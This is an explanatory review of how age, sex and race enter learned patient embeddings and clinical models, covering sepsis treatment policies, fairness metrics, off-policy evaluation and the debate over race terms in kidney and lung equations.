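# Demographic information in learned patient representations: effects on clinical decisions, measurement and mitigation

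## What is a learned patient representation, and how do demographics get into it?

A learned patient representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that summarises a patient's recorded data. A machine-learning model called an encoder computes it, and downstream models use it as input to predict outcomes or recommend treatments. Hospital data include irregular measurements, free-text notes and images, which ordinary statistical models handle badly. The encoder converts these data into a fixed-length vector that many downstream models can use. The vector can contain information about age, sex and race, either because developers include it or because other data in the record correlate with it, and this information can affect predictions and recommendations.

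### One patient, from monitor to recommendation

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis, a suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Her record lists her race as Black. Twelve hours after admission, her heart rate is 112 beats a minute, her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg and her blood lactate is 3.4 mmol/L. Over the next hour, some of these are measured again and others are not. After two days, her record contains hundreds of readings and drug doses at uneven intervals.

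Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Clin-JEPA*, built an encoder for records of this kind. They wrote out each hour's readings as plain text, passed the text through a language model and kept 4,096 numbers from the model's internal state as a vector representing that hour. A second network predicted the next hour's vector from the earlier vectors and the treatments given. They trained the two networks together so that the encoder would learn to produce vectors that make the patient's course predictable. This training is self-supervised, meaning that nobody has to label the data, because the next hour of the record supplies the right answer. They then stopped training the encoder, which makes its outputs frozen embeddings, and fitted small classifiers to one set of embeddings for 34 yes-or-no tasks, including predicting death in intensive care.

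The main attraction of a learned representation is that it can be reused across tasks. *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* (2026) describes general-purpose patient representations as the aim of foundation models for health records, which are large encoders that developers train once on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Learning the representation separately can also improve accuracy. In *Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients* (2026), learning the embedding first and then fitting a separate classifier to predict death in intensive care worked better than training a single model end to end.

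For drug doses, the downstream model is a treatment policy, a rule that maps the patient's state to a treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy for sepsis that chooses among 25 options every four hours, combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. An algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward using only past records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

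If x is the record, the encoder E computes z = E(x), a classifier f returns a risk f(z), and a policy π returns a dose π(z). Neither f nor π has any other access to x, so neither can use information that E drops. Gottesman and colleagues point out that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so a policy learned from a summary that dropped severity could attribute the deaths to the drugs. The representation therefore has to retain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This can include demographics. If doctors treated older patients less aggressively, and age also affects survival, then a policy learned from a summary without age would misjudge the drugs' effects.

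The choice of summary also greatly affects which treatments are recommended. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis treatment policy that used only the patient's cluster. When they repeated the clustering from four other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

### Three routes into the vector

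The simplest way for demographics to enter a representation is as explicit input. Yang and colleagues give their encoder a line such as "Age: 53 years. Gender: Male. Race: White." along with the hourly readings. The vector for that line comes first in the sequence, where the forecasting network can use it at every hour. Developers differ in which demographics they include. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, offered their sepsis encoders age and gender but not race.

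Even after the demographic line is deleted from a patient's record, a model can partly infer the missing attributes from other variables, called proxies. For example, a nurse's note may refer to the patient as "she". Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, depends on muscle mass and so differs on average between men and women. Chest X-rays contain more information about sex, age and race than radiologists can read from them, according to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

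Models can partly predict a patient's recorded race or ethnicity from vital signs on a bedside monitor. *Bias in vital signs?* trained models to do this using four vital signs from 10,763 critical-care admissions, with the groups matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity. For White against Black patients, the models reached an AUROC of 0.74, which means they would rank a random pair, one patient from each group, in the right order about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups differed very slightly in heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation measured through the skin, but not significantly in oxygen saturation measured invasively. This suggests that part of the signal comes from the skin sensor rather than the patient's blood.

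Some proxies are unrelated to the patient's body. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of cancer slides in which one hospital stained its tissue differently and also had a larger share of patients with African ancestry. A model that learns to detect the stain therefore also learns some information about ancestry.

The remaining route is the training target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained one model with race as an input and one without. Both predicted admission from the emergency department, which is a decision that staff make. If staff admitted one group less often than another at equal severity, both models would train on that difference, whether or not race was an input.

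A diagnosis can differ by group in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe an equation that estimates kidney function. Its developers found that its estimates were too low for Black patients, so they added a race term that raised them. Fewer Black patients then received a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease. Under that equation, the woman in the example could lack a kidney diagnosis that a White woman with the same creatinine would have. A model trained to reproduce the recorded diagnosis makes fewer errors if it can distinguish the two women, so training favors retaining race or a proxy for it.

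Self-supervised encoders also have this problem, although they need no diagnosis labels. *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* notes that future clinical events may depend on healthcare decisions as well as on the patient's state. An encoder that learns to predict the next entry in a record is partly predicting what staff will do.

### What the recorded categories are

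Race in these datasets is an administrative field, which Chen and colleagues say usually comes from a dropdown menu that allows only one choice. They treat race as a social construct, with more genetic variation within any one race than between races. The same person may be classified as a different race in another country. The category is also a proxy for income, history and access to care, none of which it records.

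Researchers then group the race field in different ways. Two papers use MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) assigns each patient the race that appears most often across admissions, because the entries for one person can disagree, and compares White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino patients. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the same field to White, Black, Asian and Other. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses X-rays from a different hospital, with labels that fold Hispanic ethnicity into the race groups. A "race gap" is therefore not quite the same quantity in each paper.

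Ancestry, meaning where a person's ancestors came from, is closer to biology and sometimes matters clinically. Chen and colleagues give the example of EGFR mutations, which guide the choice of lung-cancer drugs and are common in patients with Asian ancestry. They would prefer to discuss ancestry directly, but most institutions do not routinely record it.

Age and sex are different because both directly affect the body, and disease can produce the same effects. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, uses the example of glaucoma, an eye disease. Glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If a glaucoma model gets worse after its developers remove age from the representation, the model may have been flagging eyes for looking old, a shortcut that harms healthy older patients. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of age, so that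 removing age also removed some of the signs of glaucoma. Sharma calls this second case overlap, and in it the model was using medically valid signs of disease.

The 72-year-old with sepsis raises the same problem. A model might predict a higher risk for her because ageing kidneys and hearts tolerate infection badly, or because the hospital's older patients received less treatment and died more often. With age and sex, the difficulty is telling whether the model has learned physiology or a shortcut such as these past differences in treatment. With race, we first have to ask what the category is a proxy for.

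### Encoding, dependence and subgroup gap

Using the same frozen embedding, Kim and colleagues separately measure whether a model encodes a patient's sex, whether it uses that information, and whether it works worse for one sex. These properties are easy to confuse, but a simplified example shows why one does not necessarily imply the others. Suppose the patient vector contains only two numbers. The first tracks how ill the patient is, and the second is 1 for women and 0 for men.

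Encoding is how well a classifier, called a probe, can predict the attribute from the representation. The probe is usually a small model fitted to the frozen embedding. Here it only has to copy the second number, so its AUROC for sex is 1.0, the strongest encoding possible. This AUROC doesn't measure whether or how any other model uses that number.

Dependence is how much a downstream prediction changes when researchers remove or alter the attribute's signal. If the model that predicts death multiplies the second number by zero, setting that number to a constant changes no prediction, so dependence is zero even though the number encodes sex perfectly. If the model instead uses the number to raise every woman's predicted risk, setting it to a constant changes predictions, so dependence is positive.

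Real vectors do not have one number reserved for sex, so Kim and colleagues estimate the part of the embedding that a linear formula can predict from the attribute, subtract it, refit the classifier and record the fall in AUROC:

dependence = AUROC(original embedding) − AUROC(embedding with the attribute's linear signal removed)

For a two-valued attribute, the subtraction in effect moves the two groups' average vectors together. If the women in the unit are sicker on average, it also removes that difference in severity, so the AUROC can fall even if the model predicting death gave no weight to sex itself. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure associational and do not treat it as proof that a model relies on the attribute itself.

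A subgroup gap is the difference in a performance or error measure between groups. Suppose the death model again ignores the second number, but staff draw lactate less often from women, so the first number is a noisier indicator of their illness. The model might then reach an AUROC of 0.85 for men and 0.75 for women, a gap of 0.10, even though its weight on sex is still zero. Conversely, a model may shrink a gap by using sex to interpret creatinine correctly.

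### Measuring errors in two groups

The size of a gap depends on the measure. Suppose a downstream model gives every patient a risk score and flags those who score at or above a single threshold. The table below gives invented counts for two groups of 1,000 patients each.

| | Group 1, died | Group 1, survived | Group 2, died | Group 2, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 160 | 70 | 90 |
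| Not flagged | 40 | 640 | 30 | 810 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. It is 80% in Group 1 (160 of 200) and 70% in Group 2 (70 of 100). The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 20% in Group 1 (160 of 800) and 10% in Group 2 (90 of 900). So the model misses a larger share of the deaths in Group 2 and raises more false alarms in Group 1.

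AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random patient who died scores higher than a random patient who survived, with ties counting half. We can treat the flag as a score with two levels. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of Group 1 pairs, only the patient who died is flagged. The two patients tie in another 32%, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In Group 2 it is 0.63 + 0.17, also 0.80. The groups have the same AUROC even though both error rates differ.

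Lotfinia and colleagues explain that this arises when one group's scores are higher overall. The model can rank patients equally well within each group, but a shared threshold falls at a different point in each group's score distribution. Changing the threshold can close the resulting gap without retraining, whereas a gap in AUROC calls for a better model.

A model is calibrated within a group if each risk score matches the share of patients with that score who have the outcome. For example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should have the outcome. In the table, 50% of the flagged patients in Group 1 died (160 of 320), compared with 44% in Group 2 (70 of 160). If a model gave every flagged patient a 50% risk, that score would be right on average for Group 1 but too high for Group 2.

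Two further measures are formal fairness criteria, which Chen and colleagues set out as equations:

- Demographic parity: P(flag | Group 1) = P(flag | Group 2). The model flags 32% of Group 1 and 16% of Group 2, so it fails.
- Equalised odds: P(flag | died, Group 1) = P(flag | died, Group 2), and the same for those who survived. Sensitivity and false-positive rate must both match, and here neither does.

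Chen and colleagues note that a model cannot satisfy all such criteria at once, as the table shows. Suppose the developers give Group 2 the same true-positive and false-positive rates as Group 1, 80% and 20%. The model now meets equalised odds, but it flags 80 patients who die and 180 who survive, 26% of the group, so demographic parity still fails. The death rate among flagged patients also differs, at 31% in Group 2 and 50% in Group 1. Raising the share flagged in Group 2 to 32%, to match Group 1, would mean flagging 320 people in a group where only 100 die. At least 220 of them would be survivors, a false-positive rate above 24%, so equalised odds would fail again. The conflict arises because 20% of patients die in Group 1 and 10% in Group 2, and a different encoder would not remove it.

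## Does giving the encoder demographic data improve its predictions and treatment policies?

Blood tests and vital signs already act as proxies for age and sex, so entering them separately might add little. Killian and colleagues tested this in 2020 when they compared encoders for sepsis treatment. Most of the encoders predicted better with the extra data, but those data were only partly demographic. The evidence that the extra data improve treatment is also much weaker than the evidence that they improve prediction.

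### The sepsis experiment

The study used 19,418 adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database MIMIC-IV. Just over 9% of them died within 48 hours of their last observation. The records cover up to 72 hours around the presumed onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps. Each step includes 33 measurements that change over time, such as heart rate, lactate and creatinine, and the treatment, which is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.

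Killian and colleagues trained each encoder to predict the patient's next set of measurements. If O_t is the 33 measurements at step t and A_t is the treatment at that step, the encoder ψ computes a state S_t from the history. A decoder φ then combines that state with the current treatment to make the prediction:

S_t = ψ(O_0, …, O_t, A_0, …, A_{t−1})

Ô_{t+1} = φ(S_t, A_t)

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared error between the predicted measurements Ô_{t+1} and the real ones. The state S_t is the patient representation.

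The researchers appended five extra features, D_t, to each observation, so the encoder received [O_t, D_t]. The decoder still predicted only the original 33 measurements, so the five features could lower the error only if they contained information about how those measurements would change.

Six of the seven encoders were recurrent, meaning they update the state at each step and can retain earlier measurements. The seventh, a plain autoencoder, encodes each step separately. The researchers tried state vectors of 4 to 256 numbers, with five random starting points. Vectors longer than 64 numbers did not reduce the error further. The table lists each encoder's lowest error and compares the policies learned from the encoders' states.

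| Encoder | Lowest error | Five features used for lowest error | Five features used for best policy | Estimated value of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.4654 | Yes | Yes | Below autoencoder |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.4658 | Yes | Yes | Above autoencoder |
| Approximate information state | 0.4679 | Yes | Yes | Above autoencoder |
| ODE-RNN | 0.4698 | Yes | No | Below autoencoder |
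| Plain autoencoder | 0.4804 | Yes | Yes | (baseline) |
| Neural CDE | 0.4887 | Yes | Yes | Highest by far |
| Deep signature transform | 0.5863 | No | Yes | Below autoencoder |

The researchers rescaled every measurement to the same spread, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Six of the seven encoders had their lowest error with the five features, so the features usually helped. The paper plots the improvement but does not tabulate it, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

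Every encoder except the ODE-RNN also produced its best policy when given the demographic features. (The exception appears in the paper's results section, but the discussion section includes all seven encoders in this finding.) However, a lower prediction error is poor evidence that a representation will lead to better treatment. The decoupled dynamics module had the lowest error, but its policy scored below the plain autoencoder's. The neural CDE had the second-highest error and by far the best-scoring policy.

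In a further experiment, Killian and colleagues pushed the representation towards three severity scores that hospitals use, called SOFA, SAPS II and OASIS. They subtracted a correlation term from the training loss:

Loss = prediction error − λρ(S_t)

Here ρ combines the state's correlations with the three scores, and λ sets their weight. With this term in place, adding the five features raised the autoencoder's average correlation with SAPS II from 0.38 to 0.50 and with OASIS from 0.62 to 0.66. Its correlation with SOFA hardly changed, from 0.66 to 0.65.

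The researchers took this as a sign that severity scores are entangled with demographics, and they left the implications for fairness to later work. Part of the explanation is that SAPS II and OASIS both add points for age, while SOFA scores only organ function. An encoder that receives age can therefore match the first two scores more closely without describing the illness any better. In any case, the correlation term made predictions slightly worse for most encoders and did not clearly improve the policies.

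### Only two of the five features are demographic

An appendix to the paper lists the five features: age, gender, weight, ventilation status and readmission status. Race is not among them, so the study provides no evidence about race as an input. Only age and gender are demographic in the ordinary sense. Weight is a body measurement, and readmission is part of the patient's medical history. Ventilation status records whether a machine is helping the patient breathe, so it indicates both treatment and severe illness.

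Ventilation status alone could explain much of the improvement. The 33 measurements include breathing rate, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in arterial blood, all of which a ventilator sets or directly affects. An encoder that receives ventilation status could predict these measurements better even if age and gender contributed nothing.

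Killian and colleagues added the five features only together, so their results cannot separate the contribution of age from that of the ventilator. The experiment is good evidence for giving an encoder more context about the patient, but it does little to show that demographics are the useful part.

### Learning a policy from past records

The policies came from a form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after giving treatment a in state s and following the best available policy from then on. For each step in the records, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

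target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the patient's next state, and γ is a number at or just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the possible next treatments a′.

This works well when the algorithm can try its preferred treatment and correct its estimate, but it cannot do that with past records. The maximum includes treatments that doctors almost never gave in states like s′, and the estimates for those treatments are guesses. If a guess is too high, the maximum selects it and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

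In Gottesman and colleagues' work on sepsis, the learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data had no records of similar patients going untreated, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had known bad outcomes.

Killian and colleagues used discretised batch-constrained Q-learning, an algorithm by Scott Fujimoto and colleagues that avoids rarely used treatments. It has three steps:

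1. Estimate how often clinicians chose each treatment in a given state.
2. Divide each of these probabilities by that of the most common treatment, and rule out any treatment whose ratio falls below a threshold. Killian and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3.
3. Choose the treatment with the highest Q among those that remain, both when computing the target and when making a recommendation.

Suppose that in some state clinicians gave 50% of patients a low dose, 45% a medium dose and 5% nothing. The cut-off is 0.3 × 50% = 15%, so the algorithm rules out giving nothing, however high the Q of that option, and chooses between the low and medium doses. The estimate in the first step also depends on the state, so adding age to the state can change which treatments the algorithm considers as well as how it ranks them.

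### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Nobody treated patients with the policies in this study. To estimate how well they would have worked, Killian and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have recommended. For patient n, the weight is a product over all the treatment decisions:

w_n = product over t of π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

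The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient actually received, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would choose it. If R_n is the patient's reward, the estimated value of the policy is

V = Σ w_n R_n / Σ w_n

Suppose clinicians decide twice whether to give each patient fluid. They give it half the time, and the new policy gives it with probability 0.8. Each decision to give fluid multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each decision to withhold it multiplies the weight by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death.

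| Patient | Treatment | Outcome | Weight | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fluid, fluid | Survived | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | +256 |
| B | Fluid, none | Died | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | −64 |
| C | None, none | Survived | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | +16 |
| Total | | | 3.36 | +208 |

The estimated value of the new policy is 208/3.36, or about 62. The unweighted average reward for the three patients is 33, so the new policy looks better than the clinicians' care. But Patient A accounts for 76% of the total weight, and the estimate would have been about −90 if Patient A had died.

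The problem is worse for a policy that always makes the same choice in a given state. If the new policy always gave fluid, Patients B and C would have weights of zero, because each received a treatment that the policy would never choose. The estimate would then be a perfect 100, based only on one patient who survived.

### How fragile these estimates are

Real sepsis data have the same weakness. Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a learned policy on 3,855 test patients and found that, on average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients overall, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the clinicians' treatment to differ from the policy's. Even with a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

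The batch constraint keeps Killian and colleagues' policies closer to what clinicians did, which should leave more patients with nonzero weight. However, the paper does not report how many of its roughly 2,900 test patients had nonzero weight. The denominators of the weights also came from a network trained to imitate clinicians, so any error in that network affects the weights.

Importance sampling can also favour an obviously bad policy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' weighted estimates, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared better than any other policy, including the clinicians' own. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards that estimate, and they were less ill to begin with.

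Some researchers use a simpler check, but it is no more reliable. They plot death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If deaths are lowest where the gap is zero, the policy seems right. Gottesman and colleagues got the expected U-shaped curve for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Because sicker patients receive larger doses, severity alone can produce much of the curve.

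Treatment recommendations can also change with the choice of representation. As described earlier, restarting Gottesman and colleagues' clustering changed most of the recommended treatments. When they used 200 clusters instead of 100, the new policies agreed with the original on only 14% of treatment choices. Adding five features to an encoder also changes the representation, so it could change many recommendations even if the features contained no useful information.

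This makes the better policy scores in Killian and colleagues' study hard to interpret. The scores are averages over five random starting points, and the demographic features helped with six of the seven encoders, which makes pure luck less likely. But all the encoders used the same test patients, so the seven results are not independent, and a few heavily weighted patients could have influenced many of the scores.

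The study also reports no results by group, such as separate prediction errors or policy values for women and men or for older and younger patients. An average improvement could therefore hide worse results for some groups. Killian and colleagues proposed measuring, in future work, any performance loss that arises when demographic information carries bias into the representation.

### Demographic inputs in current foundation models

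Several health-record models from 2025 and 2026 take demographic attributes as inputs. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes Comet, a family of models from the health-records company Epic, trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet represents a record as a sequence of tokens, most of which stand for events such as a diagnosis or a test result, and learns to predict the next token. Running the model many times simulates many possible futures for a patient. If 8 of 80 simulated futures include a stroke, the predicted risk of stroke is 10%.

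Each of Comet's sequences begins with tokens for sex, race and five-year age band at the first recorded visit. The model can take in only 8,192 tokens at once, so the software cuts longer records from the beginning, removing the demographic tokens first. Comet therefore makes predictions for the patients with the longest histories without being given their sex or race, although their records contain the most proxies for both.

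*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes Comet's successor, which draws on data from 191 million patients and accepts twice as many tokens. It keeps the sex and race tokens and records age more precisely, in one-year bands for most patients and one-day bands for the first week of life. Its AUROC for predicting 30-day readmission in adults was 0.799, compared with 0.772 for Comet. The developers also enlarged the model and added vital signs and other new data, so the more precise ages may have contributed little to the improvement.

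Comparisons between models have the same difficulty. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared six models on up to 14 prediction tasks, using records from Columbia University's medical centre and MIMIC-IV. All six receive demographic data, but they handle age differently. MOTOR feeds the patient's age into every layer of its network, CEHR-GPT places one age token at the start of the record, and the LLaMA and Mamba models don't explicitly encode age as time passes.

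The AUROC rankings provide little evidence about whether a detailed encoding of age helps. MOTOR and CORE-BEHRT both attach age to each event, but MOTOR ranked first in both datasets and CORE-BEHRT ranked last. The models also have different training objectives, and MOTOR uses laboratory tests and procedures, which CORE-BEHRT has no access to.

Race is often missing from patient records. Jeanselme and colleagues found no recorded race for 61.7% of the Columbia patients and 44.5% of the MIMIC-IV patients. In Nagarathnam and colleagues' data, race is unspecified for about 26 million of the 191 million patients. For these patients, a race input indicates only that the field is empty, which may reflect where and how often they received care.

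Other developers have built demographic data into their models. *Transformer patient embedding using electronic health records enables patient stratification* describes embedding models whose training data included birth decade, gender, race and ethnicity for 102,740 patients. *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (2025) proposes a foundation model centred on age and gender, intended to improve predictions for many diseases. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) evaluates a model on both fairness and accuracy.

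### Accuracy without age and sex

The most direct way to find out what demographic inputs contribute is to remove them and change nothing else. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports such a test on a model that predicts a range of complications from a cancer patient's age, sex and sequence of routine laboratory results. This model is more specialised than the foundation models above.

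On test patients from the same source as the training data, the full model had a median AUROC of 0.740 across diagnoses. Removing sex from the inputs lowered the median by 0.004, removing age raised it by 0.004, and removing both raised it by 0.002. These changes are negligible. By comparison, switching off the model's ensemble, which combines several models' predictions, lowered the median by 0.037.

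Age and sex mattered more on data from other sources. Removing both lowered the median AUROC from 0.642 to 0.619 on MIMIC-IV and from 0.616 to 0.597 on CoMMpass, a dataset of patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma. This may be because laboratory practices and patient populations differ between hospitals, while age and sex mean much the same everywhere, so they become more useful when the laboratory patterns differ from those in the training data.

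The CoMMpass results are not entirely consistent, though. Removing sex alone worsened performance by 0.029, while removing both sex and age worsened it by only 0.019. If each input contributed separately, removing both should have worsened performance at least as much as removing one. Differences of about 0.01 in this dataset may therefore be noise, and the apparent benefit of age and sex is only two or three times that size.

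Laboratory results such as creatinine are proxies for sex, so the model can still partly infer sex after the explicit input is removed. The test therefore measures only what the explicit age and sex inputs add to the laboratory results, and the negligible change on the original data does not show that the model's predictions were independent of age and sex.

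## Should race, sex and age be model inputs at all?

The sepsis encoders described above usually predicted better on average when they received age, gender and three other features. This does not settle whether a model should have demographic inputs, because the average can improve while predictions for one group get worse, and an input can improve predictions by reproducing the effects of unequal care.

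Most of the dispute is about race, and doctors have argued about it mainly over simple equations rather than learned representations. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. These equations have only a few inputs, so the effect of the race term is easy to see. The kidney and lung equations that replaced the race-based ones still use age and sex, which are less contested because both directly affect those organs.

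### When the same record means different things

Leaving race out of a model can cause errors if a recorded value is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied this problem using family history of colorectal cancer, a known risk factor. Earlier studies found that White patients' family histories of cancer are better known and documented. A record of "no family history" is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White patient.

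The study followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. About 69% were Black and the rest were White. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%). Yet slightly more of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% vs. 1.3%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no difference among Black participants.

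Zink and colleagues then fitted two models of ten-year risk. Both used age, sex, family history, screening history and lifestyle. The second added race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The table shows each model's odds relative to those for a White participant with no known family history and the same other inputs.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
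| White, known family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, known family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race uses a value of 1.26 for everyone, which is too low for White participants and too high for Black participants. It also misses the higher risk among Black participants with no known family history, who make up the great majority of Black participants.

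Adding race barely improved the ranking of patients, with AUROC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for White participants. It had a larger effect on calibration. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race reduced both errors. Adding race also raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic used the model to decide whom to screen, removing race would mean screening fewer Black patients.

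Unequal data quality explains only part of this result. Suppose that 8.4% of Black participants really had a family history, the same share as White participants report, and that it raised their odds by the same 80%. The unreported cases would raise the average odds among Black participants with no known history by about 2%, far less than the 38% in the table. Zink and colleagues suggest that differences in screening, access to care and environment also contribute.

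The race input in this model therefore corrects for a poorly recorded variable and stands in for causes of cancer that the data do not include. Critics of race inputs object mainly to the second use.

### What the kidney race term did

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made the standard case against race correction, arguing that it can direct more attention and resources to White patients than to minorities. A race term can also make a difference with social causes look biological, which discourages people from investigating those causes.

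The best-known example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which indicates how well the kidneys filter blood. An equation calculates it from creatinine, and a higher value means better kidney function. The equation's developers added a race term because its estimates were too low for Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* puts the increase at about 16% and traces it to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and so more creatinine. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* (Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that an older equation raised the estimate by 21%. Each equation applied its correction to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass.

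The correction could delay a transplant. In the United States, kidney patients can start accruing waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20 or below. If a Black patient had an eGFR of 18 without the race term, adding 16% would raise it to about 21, so the waiting time would not start. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in July 2022, and in January 2023 it began restoring the waiting time that Black candidates had lost (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

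Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy using data on 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants*. Boston Medical Center, where Khazanchi works, reports an average gain of 1.7 years and links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in transplant practice may explain some of the increase.

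The number of people whose diagnosis changes depends on how developers remove the race term. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated the effect of simply deleting it. About 981,000 more Black adults would have an eGFR below 60, the usual threshold for chronic kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%.

The developers instead fitted a new equation without race in 2021, which changed the estimates for everyone. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022) applied the old and new equations to national survey data and estimated that 5.5 million US adults would change disease stage. About 1.0 million Black adults would move to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million non-Black adults would move to a less severe one.

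It is less clear whether the new stages are more accurate. Walther and colleagues checked how often patients had complications such as anaemia. Of the Black patients who moved from stage 3a to the more severe stage 3b, 35.0% had anaemia, close to the 34.4% of people whom both equations placed in 3b. But 6.6% of the Black patients newly placed in stage 3a had anaemia, compared with 15.6% of people whom both equations placed there.

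Comparisons with directly measured kidney function are also mixed. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes one study in which the refitted equation had modest bias and another in which leaving out race clearly reduced accuracy. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which argues for keeping race, cites results from Paris, where the new equation overestimated kidney function by 3.2 units in White patients and underestimated it by 5.1 units in Black patients. Some error in one or both groups is unavoidable when an equation uses only creatinine, age and sex.

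Most medical societies that have reviewed their equations have chosen to remove race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi list revised equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept race in their calculators for thoracic surgery and fracture risk because removing it would have made them too inaccurate for underserved groups. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing move away from race-based tools. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for medication decisions to use race-free estimates of kidney function.

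### Removing race from lung-function equations

A lung-function test compares the air a patient breathes out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The widely used 2012 equations for calculating the expected amount also included race. Healthy Black participants in the reference data breathed out less air on average, so the equations set a lower expected value for Black patients. If pollution or poverty caused part of that difference, the equations treated the damage as normal.

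Since 2023 the American Thoracic Society has recommended a single equation for everyone. Its developers used the same data but gave four racial groups equal weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that this average still contains an assumption about why the groups differ. They measure the assumption as a fraction:

φ = (new expected value − old Black expected value) / (old White expected value − old Black expected value)

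The equation treats the whole gap between Black and White patients as normal if φ is 0, and as the result of harmful exposures if φ is 1. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that the new equation has a φ of about 0.62 for the volume that Black adults breathe out in one second. This value is a by-product of the weighting. An earlier study by the same researchers attributed only 26% of the gap to social and environmental causes.

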